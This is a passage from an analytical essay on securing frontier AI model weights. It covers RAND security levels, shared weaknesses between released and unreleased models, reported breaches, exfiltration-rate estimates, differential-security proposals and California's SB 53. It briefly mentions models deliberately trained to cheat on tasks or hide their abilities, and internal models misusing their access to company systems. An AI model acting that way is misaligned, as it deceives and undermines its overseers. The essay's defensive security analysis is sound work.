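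RAND (2024) lists measures that directly protect the weights separately from those that protect staff, devices and the wider network. The table sorts some of these measures by whether a developer could apply them to a single model.

| Protection | Can it differ between models? |
|---|---|
| Who may reach the weights | Yes |
| Which cluster runs the model, and what that cluster connects to | Yes, if a suitable cluster exists |
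| Limits on how fast data can leave | Yes, if the equipment supports them |
| Monitoring of access to the weights | Yes |
| Guards and physical checks | Only if the models are in different places |
| Staff vetting and insider-threat programmes | Partly, since some staff work on several models |
| Login systems and employees' devices | Mostly shared |
| Hardware and software suppliers | Mostly shared |

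RAND's experts disagreed about cutting the number of people with access to the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a developer reduced that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Isolation is harder to maintain after release. RAND's SL5 exempts weights in production use from its network isolation, and RAND says developers need more research before they can serve customers while meeting that level. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, lists as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users at all under those conditions. A developer might therefore be able to guard a model very closely during research but have to relax some of that protection at launch to serve customers, regardless of how much it thought a thief would gain.

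Even before a model is released, isolation protects only the isolated copies, and RAND warns that a less secure copy elsewhere defeats an otherwise comprehensive defence. For example, isolating Anthropic's Mythos 5 would do little to prevent theft while the servers for Fable 5 held the same weights.

### What all the models share

A thief can start by breaking into a system that doesn't hold the model. In one of RAND's examples, hackers broke into a poorly protected test server at the Sands casino company, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials from it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. If a developer neglected the systems around its released models, an intruder might reach the unreleased ones in a similar way.

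OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

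In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They were not reported to have come close to any weights, but the break-in shows that employees' accounts on a released product can affect the security of the company behind it.

Staff are another weakness that released and unreleased models share. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel and meetings. A stricter access list for one model might keep such a person from its weights, but only company-wide vetting and monitoring would be likely to catch him.

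RAND adds that heavy spending on one kind of defence does not make up for gaps in another. Strong software controls around an unreleased model help little if someone can bribe an administrator or physically reach the machines. Closing those gaps also makes many of the developer's released models safer, at little extra cost.

This weakens the stronger version of the argument, that developers should guard released models less closely. A developer could save something by relaxing measures that apply only to a released model, such as limits on its traffic, but cutting back much on staff vetting or login security would expose the next model too.

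Research methods are even harder to protect by guarding a particular model. RAND points out in a later report that a developer can centralise and secure weights, whereas research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival could therefore still learn how the developer made an unreleased model, even if its weights were closely guarded.

### Defences that take years

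A developer can apply some protections to a single model quickly. OpenAI could pause work on Astra within a day of its assessment, and it changed many of its research environments within weeks. But it could not have redesigned its data centres or chips in the 27 days between that assessment and the start of Astra's limited release.

RAND says some SL5 measures may take years. Thiergart's task force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, set out in 2025 to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the necessary infrastructure should ideally be ready in one or two years, and that the work was already about three years late.

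A developer that waits until a model proves dangerous will have only the defences it started building several models earlier. RAND recommends that organisations in a hurry start the slow measures for higher security levels while they are still finishing the lower ones. The developer has to invest in these measures before it knows which model will need them, or whether that model will already be released by the time they are ready.

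Shared defences can also take a lot of money, staff time and computing. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people worked on hundreds of systems. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of workloads were still paused. Monitoring alone added computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the model use it covered.

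The Reuters account suggests that OpenAI was slow to accept such trade-offs. Some staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and several thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its test sandboxes, which employees often modified. OpenAI says it now does. These accounts are mostly anonymous, and the company disputes the general picture, but they are consistent with its decision to reassign a quarter of its production engineers only after the Hugging Face attack.

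OpenAI therefore found more people for security, apparently without taking them from the protection of models already on sale.

### Brundage's adjustable vault

In his 2025 essay, Brundage argues that developers should learn to protect some weights extremely well, rather than everything. Companies are only months ahead of their competitors, he says, so no single company could sustain a measure that slowed research by half. He thinks weights are well suited to strong protection because they are very large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Even researchers can usually send requests to a model without being able to copy it.

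He imagines a data centre that weights cannot leave unless several people approve the transfer. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a certain volume. For a more sensitive model, the developer would turn a "security vs. convenience" knob further towards security.

The size of the weights makes limits on outgoing data attractive. Take the earlier server that handles 60 conversations, with a 0.53-terabyte copy of the weights. If each conversation produces 50 tokens a second, at about 4.5 bytes each, the server sends out roughly 1.2 gigabytes of text a day. Suppose a thief can hide stolen data in 1 per cent of that traffic. Then

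days needed = size of weights ÷ (servers controlled × daily output per server × 0.01)

| Servers the thief controls | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 124 years |
| 100 | About 15 months |
| 17,000 | Under 3 days |

A limit on each server therefore protects a small research cluster well, but it protects a large public service much less if a flaw in the common software gives the thief control of the whole fleet. The thief must also be unable to switch the limit off, which is why RAND asks for hardware-enforced limits at SL4. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some considering it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, and others thinking it ineffective and very disruptive.

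Brundage also wants public investment in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but it was not ready for production in 2024. Brundage likewise said the available versions could not handle production-size models.

His case partly supports premise 5, since a developer with such a vault could give different models different settings. But somebody has to build the vault first, and most of that work is the same whichever model goes inside. He also doesn't base the settings on release date. His examples of weights worth protecting are ones that cost billions of dollars to train, were trained on very sensitive data or perform very sensitive tasks, and a released model could fit any of these descriptions.

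### The "differential security" proposal

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a rule for deciding how closely to guard a model. Its author, Theo Bearman, published it on 21 May 2026 in the newsletter *The Attack Surface*. In *Introducing The Attack Surface*, Bearman, Mittelsteadt and Kraprayoon (2026) describe themselves as researchers on the Frontier Security team at the think tank IAPS.

Under Bearman's proposal, a company would first list all the models it uses internally, including modified versions of models it sells. An automated process would pick out those that need full testing and a risk assessment. The assessment would cover what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what would happen if somebody stole it or it acted against the company. Any internal model that posed more risk than the company's best public model would get stricter security by default, strong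 enough to stop at least the state-backed attackers that SL4 is meant for.

His list includes "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for example by cheating on tasks or hiding their abilities. Some might never be tested for dangerous abilities because the company doesn't plan to sell them. A process that covers every internal model would close this gap.

The proposal is less suited to preventing theft than to addressing some other risks. A helpful-only version of a released model would probably qualify for the stricter default, but a thief could get much the same abilities by stealing the ordinary version and doing some modest fine-tuning. Guarding the helpful-only version at SL4 and the ordinary one at SL3 would leave that easier route open. The stricter default makes more sense when the internal model is much more capable than the released one, or when the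 worry is that a model with access to the company's own systems will misuse that access.

The comparison with the best public model also changes whenever a company releases a stronger one. An internal model of similar ability to the new release may no longer stand out, and it could lose its stricter default even though a thief barred from the API would gain as much from it as before. Bearman partly avoids this problem because he wants companies to count safeguards as well as abilities, so an internal model without filters could still rank as riskier than an equally capable product that has them.

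He points to companies' high valuations as a source of money for this, and doesn't propose relaxing security elsewhere to fund it. He expects companies to try out the stricter standard before extending it more widely. He also warns that staff must be able to tolerate the new rules, and suggests that companies survey them first.

### What company policies say

Bearman found one safety policy that he reads as accepting his principle that an internal model may need more protection than a public one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safety and security controls during development for models that have reached its Critical level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed".

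But the rule is based on capability, so it stops a developer from treating a dangerous model as safe just because customers can't use it yet, and it doesn't lower the requirement once they can. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, and said the model required stronger safeguards both during development and before release. Weaker protection after launch would be hard to justify under this rule, since selling Astra does not make it less capable.

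Bearman complains that the framework is vague about which security measures apply, when they apply, and how the company chooses them. The framework may also fail to cover models that are riskier than anything on sale but fall short of Critical, and models that nobody tests.

Anthropic's disclosures give more detail about particular controls. According to Bearman, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a system that allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. The company also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces this at the network level, while SL4 calls for limits in hardware. The report groups internal models under the names of main models, so modified versions of Claude Opus 4.6 appear to count as Opus 4.6 even if Anthropic never intends to sell them. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any of them gets extra protection.

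Anthropic also publishes security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Bearman says the roadmap shows the gap between the company's current security and where it wants to be in about a year. He treats OpenAI's explicit rule for internal models as an exception among developers' policies.

### "Unreleased model weights" in California law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its wording seems at first to separate unreleased models from released ones, as the argument does.

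The phrase could refer to weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of a model sold by API. It could also refer to the weights of a model that the developer has not yet released, in which case the requirement would lapse once the model became available by API. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, repeats the phrase in its summary without explaining it.

The unofficial copy of the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not define "unreleased". It defines "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, and "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which clearly covers an API launch. If the legislature had meant models not yet deployed, it could have used the word it had defined. Its choice of "unreleased", attached to "model weights", favours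 the broader meaning, which includes weights kept private after an API launch.

One provision suggests the opposite. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, and the report must give the model's "release date", so "release" here seems to mean roughly the same as deployment. But the phrase refers to releasing a model, which a company can do by API without releasing the weights.

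The narrower meaning would also have odd results. The law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so that access was probably deployment. If release means deployment, Mythos Preview's weights would have stopped being "unreleased" in April 2026, while Anthropic still considered the model too dangerous for general sale.

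The law's reporting rules don't distinguish between released and unreleased models either. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it results in death or injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes these incidents in the same general terms. It would be strange to require a report after a deadly theft of a released model's weights but not require the developer to explain how it meant to prevent the theft.

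According to a California State Senate press release, the bill codifies safety and security commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. The law therefore seems intended more to make existing protection binding than to end it at launch, although the press release doesn't discuss the phrase.

The broader meaning is therefore more likely, so SB 53 probably covers the weights of models sold by API but not those that anyone can download. Even on this reading, the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer has to describe its practices, follow them and avoid materially false statements about them. It could openly describe weaker protection for its released models, and the clause on weights would not clearly forbid this.
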